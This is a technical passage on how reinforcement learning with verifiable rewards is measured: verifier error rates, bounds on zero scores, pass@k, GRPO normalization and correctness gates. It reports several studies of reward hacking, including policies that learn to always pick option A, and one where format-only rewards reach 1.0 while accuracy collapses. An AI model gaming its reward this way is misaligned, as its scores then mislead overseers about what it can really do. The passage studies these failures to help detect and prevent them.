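A verifier's false positive rate (FP) is the share of wrong answers it accepts, and its false negative rate (FN) is the share of correct answers it rejects. On MATH-500, a standard set of 500 competition-style problems, a rule-based checker had a reported FN of 10.4% and an FP of zero, while a language-model verifier had an FN of 16.2% and an FP of 33.6%. At these rates, a policy with a true accuracy of 60% would have a measured accuracy of 53.8% with the first verifier and 63.7% with the second. If its true accuracy then rose by 10 percentage points, its measured accuracy would rise by about 9 points with the first and 5 with the second. A policy that got every answer wrong would score 0% with the first and 33.6% with the second.

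Ordinary verifier errors therefore can't easily produce a score of zero. A policy that is right half the time would score zero only if the verifier rejected essentially every correct answer. That can happen when the policy consistently writes its answers in a form the verifier wasn't built to handle. Many mathematics models, for instance, put the final answer in a LaTeX box, and in Xin's tests the acceptance rate for boxed answers ranged from 0% to 75.1%, depending on the setup. A published average false-negative rate can't reveal such a mismatch, but reading the raw responses for a few minutes usually will.

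The formula also assumes that the error rates stay fixed while the policy changes, and they may not. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier that, working without reference answers, rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a stronger model's. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves that what a trainer observes during this kind of training is in general not enough to detect the wrong answers that a verifier accepts. Finding them requires an audit, meaning separate feedback on whether some of the responses are correct.

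### What an observed zero proves

Suppose the verifier is sound and a policy gets none of 30 problems right. If its true success rate is p and the attempts are independent, this happens with probability (1 − p)^30. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that probability falls to 5%. For n attempts with no success,

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If a policy fails all n independent attempts, the 95% upper confidence bound on its success rate is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. A year's AIME has 30 problems, so a score of zero on it gives a bound of 9.5%. A policy that solves one problem in eleven would still score zero about 6% of the time, and the difference between 0% and 3.3% is a single problem. With no successes in 200 attempts the bound is 1.5%, and with none in 1,000 it is 0.3%.

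If a verifier recognizes only a fraction of the correct answers, the bound is looser and must be divided by that fraction. The strict-tag extractor has a recall of 0.314, so a score of zero out of 30 is compatible with a true success rate of 30%.

Sampling each problem several times gives a tighter bound on the policy's average success rate on those problems. With eight responses to each of 30 problems, n = 240 and the formula gives 1.2%. This bound does not carry over to the wider class of problems that the benchmark is supposed to represent.

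Suppose a policy always solves one type of problem, which makes up 10% of the class, and never solves the rest. A random draw of 30 problems has a 0.9^30, or about 4%, chance of containing none of the solvable type. Sampling each problem eight times or more doesn't change that figure, because every response to an unsolvable problem fails. If the policy instead had a 10% chance of solving any problem on each attempt, the 240 attempts would be independent, and the chance that all of them fail would be about one in 100 billion. Real policies fall somewhere in between. If we don't know where, the safe value of n for a claim about the benchmark's whole subject is the number of problems.

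Verifier errors cluster in the same way. Gupta and Joshi cite an intraclass correlation of 0.53 between a verifier's failures on eight responses to the same prompt. A value of 0 would mean the failures were unrelated, and a value of 1 would mean the verifier always failed on all eight responses or on none. Eight such responses carry about as much information as 1.7 independent ones, by the standard formula n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × correlation). Some of the correlation may arise because some prompts are hard to grade.

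### More than one attempt

Repeated samples are useful for a different question, which is whether the policy can solve a given problem at all. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. To estimate it, a researcher draws n responses to a problem, with n at least as large as k, and counts the c correct ones:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k responses out of n, and C(n − c, k) is the number of ways to choose k that are all wrong. With 16 responses of which 2 are correct, pass@1 is 2/16, or 12.5%, and pass@4 is 1 − 1,001/1,820, or 45%. The shortcut 1 − (1 − 0.125)^4 gives 41%, and it underestimates pass@4 on average. The benchmark's pass@k is the mean of the pass@k estimates for all problems.

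When c is zero, the estimate is zero for every k up to n, but a larger set of samples may include a correct one. A policy that solves a problem once in 200 tries will fail all of eight samples 96% of the time, but will almost certainly succeed at least once in 1,024. So an evaluation with few samples can't distinguish a policy that never solves a problem from one that occasionally does, even though reinforcement learning can build on those occasional successes.

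Large values of k have the opposite weakness, because they reward guessing. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed uniformly at random would have a pass@1 of 0.1% and a pass@1,024 of 64%.

### Right answers from wrong reasoning

A reasoning model can reach the correct answer without sound reasoning by guessing, making two errors that cancel, or assuming the result it should have derived. In *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues found correct answers with flawed deductions across different models, datasets and sampling methods, and drawing more samples did not eliminate them. Binary correctness counts these solutions as true positives because their final answers match, so they are errors only if accuracy is meant to measure reasoning.

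After reinforcement learning, a reasoning model usually beats its starting version at pass@1, but the starting version often catches up as the number of attempts, k, grows. Some researchers concluded that training only makes the model quicker to find solutions it already had. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) proposed a stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K. It uses the same formula as pass@k but counts a response only if both the written reasoning (chain of thought, or CoT) and the answer are correct.

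One study compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained by reinforcement learning. On the AIME, the starting model caught up under ordinary pass@k as k increased. Under a stricter measure, the trained model stayed ahead at every k up to 1,024 on both the 2024 and 2025 exams. The 2025 problems were published after the starting model's training data ended. The trained model's advantage was less apparent on two easier tests, and it had no advantage on a test with many physics problems.

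The same team also examined one of its own training runs. After 180 steps, the policy answered most of the easier training questions correctly nearly every time, but a substantial share of those correct answers still came from flawed reasoning. An 8-billion-parameter model graded the reasoning. The team ran it several times on each solution, tried three voting rules and checked some difficult cases by hand, but the estimated share still depends on how accurately that model grades.

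Sound reasoning can also make no difference to the answer. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) cut a model's reasoning short at each token in turn and measured how likely the model was to give its final answer from there. If that probability is the same early on as at the end, the model had settled on the answer before writing the reasoning. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 tasks, rewarding only correct answers. Accuracy generally rose, but the causal importance of the reasoning fell on 19 of the tasks.

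They also had a second model infer the answer from the reasoning, once with the question and once without, to test whether the reasoning was complete enough to stand alone. By this measure, the reasoning got worse on 17 tasks. On tasks where both measures ended up low, training the model to answer directly, with no reasoning, worked about as well or better. The accuracy gains on those tasks were real but did not reflect better reasoning. The two measures improved reliably only where accuracy had risen by more than 50 points. Briefly training the model on good worked examples beforehand largely fixed the problem.

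### A shortcut that is always right

In the next experiment, the verifier made no errors, but many of the models still learned the wrong behavior. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar, 2026) turned GSM8K problems into multiple-choice questions with four options and trained models on 1,266 of them. One version of the training set shuffled the options, while the other always made option A the correct answer. In the second version, a policy could earn the reward either by solving the problem or by choosing A.

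The test set was 135 new questions with shuffled options. After training on the shuffled version, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored about 67% and chose A 33% of the time. After training on the all-A version, it scored about 26%, close to chance, and chose A 99% of the time. The corresponding accuracies for Llama 3.1-8B were 82% and 31%. The models trained on the all-A version would have scored well on questions built like their training set. Larger Qwen2.5 models mostly avoided the shortcut, but size alone did not predict which models would.

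Some of the models that failed the test could still do the arithmetic. Mishra and colleagues counted responses whose reasoning reached the right number but whose chosen option was wrong. Binary correctness gives these responses a 0, the same score as a response that shows no understanding of how to solve the problem. By a simple numerical check, such responses made up 29% of the total from Qwen2.5-1.5B and 19% from Qwen2.5-3B, compared with almost none after training on shuffled options. A language-model judge put the figures at 43% and 66%. Both methods show a large increase, but they disagree so widely on the 3B model that its size is uncertain.

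The habit of choosing A also spread to subjects that were not in the training data. On 50 questions about biology, logic and other such subjects, Qwen2.5-1.5B chose A 77% of the time, up from 27%. After 200 more training steps with shuffled options, some models recovered, but others still favored A.

### Gains from random rewards

In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math models with rewards that were random, based only on format, or deliberately wrong. Gupta and Joshi report that accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points with random rewards and by 29.1 with correct ones. Random rewards, which carry no information about correctness, therefore produced almost three-quarters of the gain seen with correct rewards.

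When rewards are random, an answer's advantage is unrelated to its content, so over many updates training should raise the probability of correct answers about as often as it lowers it. Something other than the rewards must push training in a consistent direction, and researchers disagree about what it is.

One explanation is contamination: the model had already seen the test problems in its earlier training data. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) tests this with newly generated arithmetic problems that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could not have seen. The model improved steadily with correct rewards, but training was unstable with random or incorrect rewards, and performance collapsed with inverted rewards. These results are consistent with contamination, but the new problems are also of a different type from those in MATH-500, so the experiment doesn't rule out other causes. *Spurious Rewards Paradox*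 (2026) goes further, hypothesizing that spurious rewards switch the model from reasoning to retrieving stored answers.

A rival explanation is the training algorithm. Most versions of GRPO include clipping, which limits how far one update can change the probability of a token. According to *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025), clipped updates under random rewards mainly change the policy's entropy, which is how evenly it spreads its probability over different continuations. If the answers a policy already gives most often are mostly right, concentrating on them would raise accuracy without teaching it anything. The paper's researchers believe their training problems were not in Qwen2.5-Math's data, because the datasets are missing from its published list of sources. This weakens the claim that the model remembered the training problems, but it doesn't show that the test problems were new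 to it.

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) removed the problems from training and gave OLMo-2, an open model, random rewards for its responses to strings of random tokens. In one condition an instruction to solve a math problem came before the string, and in the other the string stood alone. After 500 steps the two conditions had sharply different accuracy, and Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern. A string of random tokens has no stored answer, so recall of the training problems can't explain the difference. The proposed explanation is that the instruction brings out useful behavior the model already has, and some of the random updates happen to reinforce it. When two checkpoints trained on identical responses with identical random rewards, one changed more than the other, so the starting point matters too.

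These explanations can all be partly true, and in each the gain comes from something the model already knew or could do. A rise in accuracy after training on a learned reward could have the same origin. The random-reward control in *Calibrated Decision Rewards* is valuable because it estimates how much of that gain would have appeared anyway.

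## How a score can rise when no answer is correct

Once a verifier has sorted a policy's answers into right and wrong, a researcher can calculate how much each kind contributes to the average reward-model score. If p is the share of answers that are correct, m1 the average score of the correct answers and m0 the average score of the wrong ones, then

mean score = p × m1 + (1 − p) × m0

This holds for any score and any policy. When p is zero, the first term disappears and the mean score is m0. The mean score can then rise only if the policy's new wrong answers score higher on average than its old ones.

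### Where the gain comes from

Suppose a policy starts with no correct answers and an average score of 0.30. After training, 4% of its answers are correct and average 0.95, while the wrong ones average 0.70. The new mean is 0.04 × 0.95 + 0.96 × 0.70 = 0.71, a rise of 0.41. If every answer were still wrong and scored 0.70, the rise would have been 0.40. The correct answers add only the remaining 0.01, because they are 4% of the total and score 0.25 higher than the wrong ones. Even if their whole improvement from 0.30 to 0.95 is counted, they account for only 0.026 of the 0.41.

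The same formula gives a lower limit on m0 in published results. If no score can exceed 1, correct answers contribute at most p to the mean, so m0 is at least (mean − p) ÷ (1 − p). In the run by Tiwari and colleagues where the average score passed 0.8, accuracy peaked at 3 to 4%. If both figures describe the same answers, the wrong answers must have averaged at least 0.79.

Under this formula, the average score can also depend only weakly on accuracy. If m1 and m0 stay fixed, raising accuracy by 10 percentage points raises the mean by 0.1 × (m1 − m0), which is 0.025 in this example. At 4% accuracy, the mean rises by the same amount if the average score of the wrong answers rises by less than 0.03. If correct answers score lower than wrong ones, as the bare "43" did in the pen example, the mean falls as accuracy rises.

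None of this explains why the wrong answers score higher. They might contain more correct steps, or they might only be better presented.

### When a high average contradicts the accuracy

A high m0 is an error for some reward models and not for others. Tiwari and colleagues report rewards above 0.9 with accuracy below 4%, but the process reward models they used estimate different things. Skywork's model estimates the probability that a solution will succeed, and Tiwari and colleagues use its score for the last step as the reward. An average probability of 0.9 is incompatible with accuracy below 4%, and the difference between them means the expected calibration error is at least 0.86. Bad luck is not a plausible explanation, because if 30 independent answers each had a 90% chance of being correct, the probability of at most one success would be below 1 in 10^27.

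One possible defense of a high score is that the probability of success depends on which model finishes the solution. A half-written solution might deserve a score of 0.9 if a strong model continued it and 0.05 if a weak one did. This could justify a high score in the middle of a solution, but not at the last step, because there is nothing left to write.

Alibaba trained its Qwen reward model to locate the first wrong step, and Tiwari and colleagues use the lowest step score as the reward. A high reward therefore means that no step looks wrong, which can be true of an answer that doesn't solve the problem. For example, the stock opening sentence that one of their policies learned to produce contains no mathematics, and so no mathematical error. A step score of 1.0 and a correctness grade of 0 can both be accurate for that sentence. But a complete solution that ends in a wrong answer must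 contain at least one wrong step, so a step score of 1.0 would be inaccurate.

Preference scores can be high even when accuracy is low, because they predict only which answer people will prefer, and people can have good reasons to prefer one wrong answer to another.

### How training favors some wrong answers over others

GRPO can learn from groups in which every answer is wrong if the reward is a graded score rather than binary correctness. Such groups are common on hard problems. *Don't Waste Mistakes* (2025) sampled 16 answers per question and found that nearly 45% of groups were entirely wrong early in training, and about 35% still were at the end. Verma saw zero reward on roughly 70% of steps in a 32-billion-parameter run, and drafted the order to stop it because it seemed not to be learning. The model was learning only from the steps that mixed right and wrong answers, where the average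 reward was 0.48.

An obvious remedy is to add a learned score s, multiplied by a small weight α, to the correctness grade c:

reward = c + α × s

In a group with no correct answers, c is 0 throughout. The group's mean reward is α times the mean score, and its standard deviation is α times the standard deviation of the scores. The advantage of each answer is therefore

(α × s − α × mean of s) ÷ (α × standard deviation of s) = (s − mean of s) ÷ standard deviation of s

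The weight α cancels. The table shows the result for four wrong answers with learned scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6.

| Learned score | Advantage from correctness alone | Advantage with α × score added, for any α > 0 | The same without the division, at α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | −1.41 | −0.02 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0 | +1.41 | +0.02 |

These figures use the standard deviation that divides by the number of answers, as Wen and colleagues do in the paper that introduced CoT-Pass@K. The cancellation is slightly inexact because of the tiny constant in the denominator. If the constant is 0.0001, the largest advantage is 1.40 at α = 0.1 and 0.83 at α = 0.001, so the constant makes much difference only when α is extremely small.

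The weight does matter when a group contains both right and wrong answers. Suppose the answer that scored 0.2 is correct and the other three are wrong. At α = 0.1, the correct answer has an advantage of +1.73 and the wrong ones have advantages between −0.59 and −0.55. The highest-scoring wrong answer would get a larger advantage than the correct one only if α exceeded 2.5. Setting α to 0.1 therefore keeps correctness dominant in mixed groups, but in all-wrong groups the learned score alone determines which answers become more probable.

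Groups in which every answer is wrong also have as much influence as other groups. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of a group's rewards, so whenever those rewards differ, the squared advantages add up to the number of answers. Four wrong answers with slightly different scores therefore produce advantages of the same overall size as four answers of which one is right.

A similar effect appears in *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards* (Gwak and Ritter, 2026), which trains models without reference answers. The main reward is +1 for agreeing with the most common answer in the group and −1 for disagreeing. An auxiliary score, computed from the model's own token probabilities, can add or subtract at most 0.05, too little to lift a dissenting answer above an agreeing one. But when every answer agrees, the main rewards are equal and the auxiliary weight approximately cancels, so a difference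 of a few hundredths produces full-sized advantages, even if the shared answer is wrong. The paper's main auxiliary score still raised a 1.7-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on four benchmarks by 2.08 points compared with training on agreement alone.

Dividing by the standard deviation also removes the size of the score differences. *CONCUR* (2026) gives an example of eight correct answers, where seven have the same auxiliary score and the eighth scores slightly lower. The eighth answer's standardized score is −2.47 however small the difference is (using seven, not eight, as the divisor in the variance). The arithmetic is the same for eight wrong answers. If the difference is only noise in the reward model, training magnifies it. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025), leaving out the division improved the quality and variety of answers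 when the reward was a learned preference score.

If the learned score is the entire reward, correctness may explain little of the variation in reward even when some answers are right. The variance of the scores has two parts. The first comes from the difference between right and wrong answers and equals p × (1 − p) × (m1 − m0)², where p is accuracy and m1 and m0 are the mean scores of right and wrong answers. The second is the variance among answers with the same correctness grade. With 4% accuracy and a gap of 0.25 between the means, the first part is 0.0024. If scores within each grade have a standard deviation of 0.1, the second part is 0.01. Correctness then accounts for about 19% of the variance, and at zero accuracy it accounts for none.

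Researchers disagree about whether a wrong answer should ever have a positive advantage. Under GRPO, it does whenever it scores above its group's average, which *CoRPO* (2025) describes as common early in training and on difficult tasks. *CoRPO* treats this as a flaw, arguing that training should never reinforce a failed attempt. Verma recommends partial credit because it has this effect, which lets a model learn from the difference between a near miss and nonsense. Verma's argument assumes that the score distinguishes the two and that better wrong answers eventually lead to right ones.

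### Leaving out the division

A variant of GRPO called Dr. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward but does not divide by the standard deviation, as *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) explains. In the example with four wrong answers, this gives advantages of −0.02, 0, 0 and +0.02 at α = 0.1. The learned score now has the small influence the developer intended, though it still favors the same answer.

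Even this protection may weaken over a long training run. Adam, the optimizer most developers use to train language models, divides each update by the recent size of the gradients. If nearly every group contains only wrong answers for many steps, the gradients are all small and Adam enlarges them, so α mostly cancels again.

Another variant, DAPO, discards groups whose answers are all right or all wrong and samples new questions to replace them. If the filter counts correct answers, this prevents the learned score from being the only thing that distinguishes the answers in a group. If the filter checks for identical total rewards, adding a learned score stops it from removing all-wrong groups, because their totals now differ.

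Leaving out the division can also stop a model from learning a secondary goal. *GDPO* (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to call software tools, with one reward for correctness and another for format. Before training, 4.74% of the model's outputs had the right format. After standard GRPO, 76.33% did, but after training without the division, none did. Average accuracy was similar, at 30.18% with the division and 29.26% without it. These are averages over five runs.

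*GDPO* proposes standardizing each reward separately before combining them, and this method reached 32.81% accuracy and 80.66% correct format. Verma tried a similar approach on a search agent and found that it made training worse. Standardizing gave minor rewards, such as the one for avoiding repeated searches, the same spread as correctness, and the policy stopped prioritizing correct answers.

Tuning the weights in a simple sum of rewards may not solve the problem either. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) analyzes cases where a policy can satisfy the main reward or an auxiliary one, but not both, and finds that under GRPO no single auxiliary weight is safe for every prompt in a varied set. In its experiments, changing the weights affected when the auxiliary reward came to dominate, but not whether it did.

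### The same pattern with rule-based rewards

A score can diverge from correctness even when it doesn't come from a learned reward model. The auditor who compared three answer extractors also trained the same half-billion-parameter model on 100 grade-school problems in three runs, each with a different reward. The first reward was 1 for putting an answer inside the required tags and 0 otherwise. The second was 1 if the right number appeared anywhere in the response. The third combined the two, with weights of 0.3 for format and 0.7 for the number. The table gives values before and after 100 training steps, with accuracy measured by the last number in the response.

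| Reward | Average reward | Share in required format | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format only | 0.438 → 1.000 | 0.438 → 1.000 | 0.228 → 0.025 |
| Right number anywhere | 0.377 → 0.498 | 0.390 → 0.062 | 0.258 → 0.335 |
| Both | 0.381 → 0.570 | 0.390 → 0.838 | 0.258 → 0.325 |

The format-only policy earned a perfect reward while losing nearly all its ability to solve the problems. Most of the drop in accuracy came in the first 20 steps, after which the reward was 0.967 and accuracy was 0.060. By the end, right and wrong answers both scored 1, so m1 equaled m0 and the average reward no longer depended on accuracy. Training could not restore accuracy, because when every answer in a group scores 1, every advantage is zero.

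With the combined reward, both format and accuracy improved, but most of the gain in the total came from format. The share of correctly formatted answers rose by 0.448, which at a weight of 0.3 accounts for 0.134 of the 0.189 increase. Someone who saw only the total would have greatly overestimated the improvement in arithmetic. Each result comes from a single run of a very small model, so the exact figures may not repeat, but the collapse in the format-only run is too large to dismiss as sampling noise.

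Verma describes how a format reward can dominate at the start of training, when the policy can't yet solve the problems. Any policy can learn to put a number in a box, so the format reward supplies nearly all the differences in reward within each group. Verma illustrates this with a sketch, not data from a run, in which a format curve rises to 1 while the accuracy curve stays flat. The format-only experiment above shows that a real policy can reach the same result.

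A reward for overlap with the reference answer can diverge from exact match more subtly. If the reference is "Marie Curie" and the policy answers "physicist Marie Curie", the answer contains both words of the reference and one extra word, so its F1 score is 0.8 but its exact-match grade is 0. Verma reports that a search agent's reward held at 0.50 while exact match fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. If that reward was F1 alone and both measures covered the same answers, the average F1 of the answers that failed exact match must have risen from about 0.32 to 0.38.

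However, Verma's book describes the reward inconsistently. One chapter calls it an F1 reward, while the chapters on the experiment describe a weighted sum of F1, a bonus for answers supported by the retrieved text, and penalties for excessive searches, repeated queries and malformed tool calls. An agent could earn the bonus and avoid the penalties without answering correctly, and by step 1,000 about 88% of the agent's answers were grounded in retrieved text. The run collapsed around step 1,302. Verma suspected that the length limit was cutting off answers and doubled it, but the collapse returned at step 1,416.

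The fall in exact match is less certain than the collapse. Elsewhere in the book, two evaluations of the same search-agent checkpoint, each with 500 questions per dataset, gave 30.8% and 23.1%. That 7.7-point difference is larger than the 6.9-point fall, so the fall is convincing only if Verma measured exact match the same way both times.

The format check and the search-agent reward are handwritten rules, and both experiments are small. They can't show how often learned reward models fail, but they show that reward can rise while accuracy falls even when no reward model has learned something false. This can happen if the reward gives credit for something a wrong answer can have.

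### Giving credit only to correct answers

A correctness gate removes that credit. In its simplest form, the trainer multiplies every secondary reward by the correctness grade:

reward = c + c × (secondary rewards)

A wrong answer then scores 0, however well it is formatted or supported. In the decomposition, m0 is zero and the mean reward is p × m1, so it cannot rise above zero until the policy produces a correct answer.

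Verma used a smoother gate for the search agent, multiplying the secondary rewards by F1 × σ(F1), where σ is the function from the Bradley–Terry model. The multiplier is 0 when F1 is 0, 0.31 when F1 is 0.5 and 0.73 when F1 is 1, so the reward does not jump suddenly at the boundary between right and wrong. However, an answer that fails exact match still earns some secondary reward if it partly overlaps with the correct one, so a little of the original problem remains. Verma reports that the gate stopped the reward hacking, and that an otherwise similar agent without it kept training but performed worse.

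A gate affects only wrong answers, so standardization can still exaggerate differences among correct ones. The example from *CONCUR* uses a gated reward. In a group of eight correct answers, one that falls slightly short of the other seven on the secondary reward has a standardized score of −2.47. In another group of eight, half the answers are correct with full secondary reward and half are wrong with none. If the two rewards have equal weights, each wrong answer's combined standardized score works out to −1.87. Training therefore discourages the slightly inferior correct answer in the first group more strongly than the wrong answers in the second.

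A strict gate gives every answer in an all-wrong group a reward of zero, so on the hardest problems it brings back the difficulty that graded scores were meant to solve. For such tasks, Verma advises training on worked examples first, starting with easier problems, or adding partial credit before introducing the gate. Like graded scores, partial credit rewards some wrong answers more than others, so it helps only if improving those answers brings the policy closer to producing a correct one.

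## When a rising score reflects partial progress

The case that better wrong answers lead toward right ones, and that a rising score can therefore be good news while exact match stays at zero, has four premises:

1. A hard problem takes many steps, and the final answer is right only if every step is.
2. Training makes the steps more reliable gradually.
3. Exact match gives credit only when every step succeeds.
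4. The graded score rises as the steps become more reliable.

Answer C to the pen problem, with its sound setup and faulty subtraction, fits this description.

### Twenty steps in a row

The simplest version of the argument treats each step as a separate trial. If a problem takes 20 steps and each one succeeds with probability q, independently of the others, the chance of a correct answer is

p = q^20

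The table gives the results for three values of q, with a five-step problem for comparison.

| Step reliability q | Success on 5 steps | Success on 20 steps | Chance that 500 attempts at 20 steps all fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3% | 0.0001% | 99.95% |
| 0.7 | 17% | 0.08% | 67% |
| 0.9 | 59% | 12% | Practically zero |

When q rises from 0.5 to 0.7, success on the 20-step problem becomes more than 800 times as likely, but an evaluation with 500 independent attempts would still record no successes about two-thirds of the time. A score equal to q would show the improvement, as would accuracy on the five-step problem, which rises from 3% to 17%.

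The formula also explains why accuracy can stay flat for a long time and then seem to rise suddenly, even when step reliability improves at a constant rate. At q = 0.7, one more percentage point of step reliability adds about 0.02 points of accuracy. At q = 0.9, it adds 2.7 points.

We can therefore infer little about step reliability from a zero on the hard problem. After 500 straight failures, the bound for zero successes still allows a success rate of up to 0.6%, which corresponds to a step reliability of 0.77. The policy could be getting anywhere from none to about three quarters of the steps right.

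### When steps do not fail independently

Real solutions depart from this model in ways that greatly change the result. For example, problems differ in difficulty. Suppose q is 0.5 on half of a benchmark's problems and 0.9 on the other half. Average step reliability is 0.7, but accuracy is 6%, about 76 times what the formula gives for a uniform 0.7. Nearly all the successes come from the easier half.

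Reasoning models can also detect a mistake and retry the step. If q is 0.7 and the policy detects half of its errors and retries each of those steps once, its effective reliability per step rises to about 0.81 and its accuracy to 1.3%. A scorer that counted the abandoned attempts as bad steps would rate this policy no higher than one that never corrected itself.

The formula can also overestimate accuracy, and this error matters most here. Suppose 19 of the 20 steps never fail and the policy can't do the twentieth at all. Average step reliability is 0.95, so the formula predicts 36% accuracy, but the true accuracy is zero. Training could have raised that average from 0.5 by perfecting the 19 steps. The improvement would be real, but it would not have produced any correct answers, and neither would more training on the same steps.

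A score averaged over steps can't distinguish between two kinds of partial progress. The policy may be getting better at everything the problem requires, in which case correct answers will follow. Or it may be getting better at the parts it can already learn, while the part that prevents a correct answer doesn't improve.

### The debate over emergent abilities

The same calculation was central to an earlier debate about model size. Researchers had reported that some abilities, such as multi-digit arithmetic, were missing in small language models and appeared abruptly in larger ones. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that the abruptness came largely from the choice of measure. If the chance of getting each token right improves smoothly with size, the chance of getting every token of a long answer right stays near zero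 and then rises steeply. When they rescored arithmetic answers from the GPT-3 family by edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn an answer into the correct one, the improvement was smooth. Larger test sets also showed that the smaller models' accuracy was low but not zero.

One reply is that people who use a model for arithmetic need the whole answer, so a jump in exact match is a real change in the model's usefulness, even if the parts of the answer improved smoothly. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) challenged the finding itself in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They found that on some tasks, performance stayed at chance until a model's error in predicting ordinary text fell below a threshold, even on continuous measures.

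*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), a second paper by Schaeffer and colleagues, also examines why accuracy on multiple-choice tests is hard to predict. A model gets a question right when it gives the correct option a higher probability than any of the listed wrong options. The correct option's probability can rise smoothly with model size and still be a poor guide to accuracy, because the probabilities of the wrong options change too.

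This debate supports the first three premises better than the fourth. Edit distance compares an answer with the correct one, so it is zero only if the answer is right. A learned reward model usually has no reference answer to compare with, and it can give a wrong answer the maximum score.

### Does a learned score follow the steps?

The most doubtful premise is that a learned score rises because the steps are becoming more reliable. The best evidence for it would be a policy that becomes more accurate when trained on process scores alone. *rePIRL* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports such a case. Its process reward model learns from worked solutions, with no labels on individual steps. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote four solutions to each of 7,000 mathematics problems. Training alternated between the reward model, which learned to score these solutions above the policy's own failed attempts, and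 the policy, which learned to raise its score. Because the reward model keeps training on the policy's latest failures, it is less likely to become outdated than a fixed one.

In most of their experiments, Wu and colleagues set the policy's reward to correctness plus a lightly weighted process score. In one variant, they removed correctness from the reward. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct started at 46.0% on MATH-500 and showed "a 13.6% improvement". This probably means 13.6 percentage points, for a final accuracy of 59.6%, because they write differences in points with a percent sign elsewhere. If it means a relative gain, the final accuracy was 52.3%. The same model trained on correctness alone reached 63.6%.

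Correctness may still have influenced training, however. The standard version of the algorithm checks the policy's solutions against the known answers. The correct solutions join Claude's as good examples for the reward model, and only the wrong ones serve as bad examples. If the variant kept this step, the known answers still shaped the scores. The policy was also right almost half the time before training, so the result is weak evidence about a policy that is almost never right.

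Gains by Qwen models on MATH-500 need a control, since random rewards can also produce them. In *Mirage or Method?* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy rose from 40.8% to 71.0% with correct rewards, 57.5% with random rewards and 55.3% with rewards for format only. Random rewards lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy on the same test from 32.5% to 26.8%. The paper argues that weak or wrong rewards work when a model can already solve many of the problems in a few tries. Contamination doesn't seem to be required, since random rewards also raised the Qwen model's accuracy from 27.2% to 53.6% on a set of logic problems it showed no sign of having memorized.

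The two Qwen models and their training recipes differ, so the random-reward gain of 16.7 points can't simply be subtracted from the *rePIRL* result. But without a random-reward run on the 3-billion-parameter model, the 13.6% is weak evidence that the process score follows step quality. The selection experiment in *rePIRL* gives more direct evidence because the policy doesn't change. The reward model chose among several answers that Qwen3-4B-Base gave to 2024 AIME problems. Its choices were more accurate than a majority vote, and their accuracy rose with the number of answers. The scores seem to contain information about correctness, at least for a policy that gets some of its answers right.

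### Better steps, same answers

In a study of physics problems with images, the scores for parts of the solution rose, but the answers did not improve with them. Lilienthal, Mukherjee and Horawalavithana (2026), in *Reward Design for Physical Reasoning in Vision-Language Models*, trained two models, Molmo 2 and Gemma 4, on about 2,000 open-ended problems. A judge model scored each response on whether it applied the right physical principle, stated the right unit, reasoned validly and reached the correct answer. The reward was a weighted sum of these scores and a format score, minus some deductions.

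The table shows how each score changed from the start to the end of training, counting only responses in the required format. All scores run from 0 to 1. The last column gives each score's correlation with correctness among responses to the same problem.

| Score | Weight | Molmo 2 | Gemma 4 | Correlation with correctness (Molmo 2, Gemma 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principle | 0.15 | 0.80 → 0.90 | 0.88 → 0.90 | 0.26, 0.42 |
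| Unit | 0.10 | 0.70 → 0.86 | 0.77 → 0.88 | 0.24, 0.35 |
| Reasoning | 0.15 | 0.38 → 0.50 | 0.60 → 0.55 | 0.64, 0.72 |
| Correctness | 0.50 | Near 0.06 throughout | 0.26 → 0.14 | |

For Molmo 2, the first three rows add about 0.05 to the reward before deductions, and correctness adds nothing. If naming the principle and getting the unit right were independent steps toward the answer, and nothing else changed, correctness should have risen from 0.06 to about 0.08, a factor of (0.90 ÷ 0.80) × (0.86 ÷ 0.70), or 1.38. Either the other steps got worse, or the improvements came in responses that failed for some other reason, or the judge's scores rose without a real improvement. We can't tell which from the data, but the second explanation is possible even if the judge scored correctly, because a model can state that energy is conserved and give its answer in joules while misreading the diagram.

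The correlations fit this account. Principle and unit were right in more than 80% of responses late in training, so they were weak predictors of which responses were correct. The reasoning score was a much better predictor, although Lilienthal and colleagues point out that one call to the judge produced all the scores, which may inflate the correlations.

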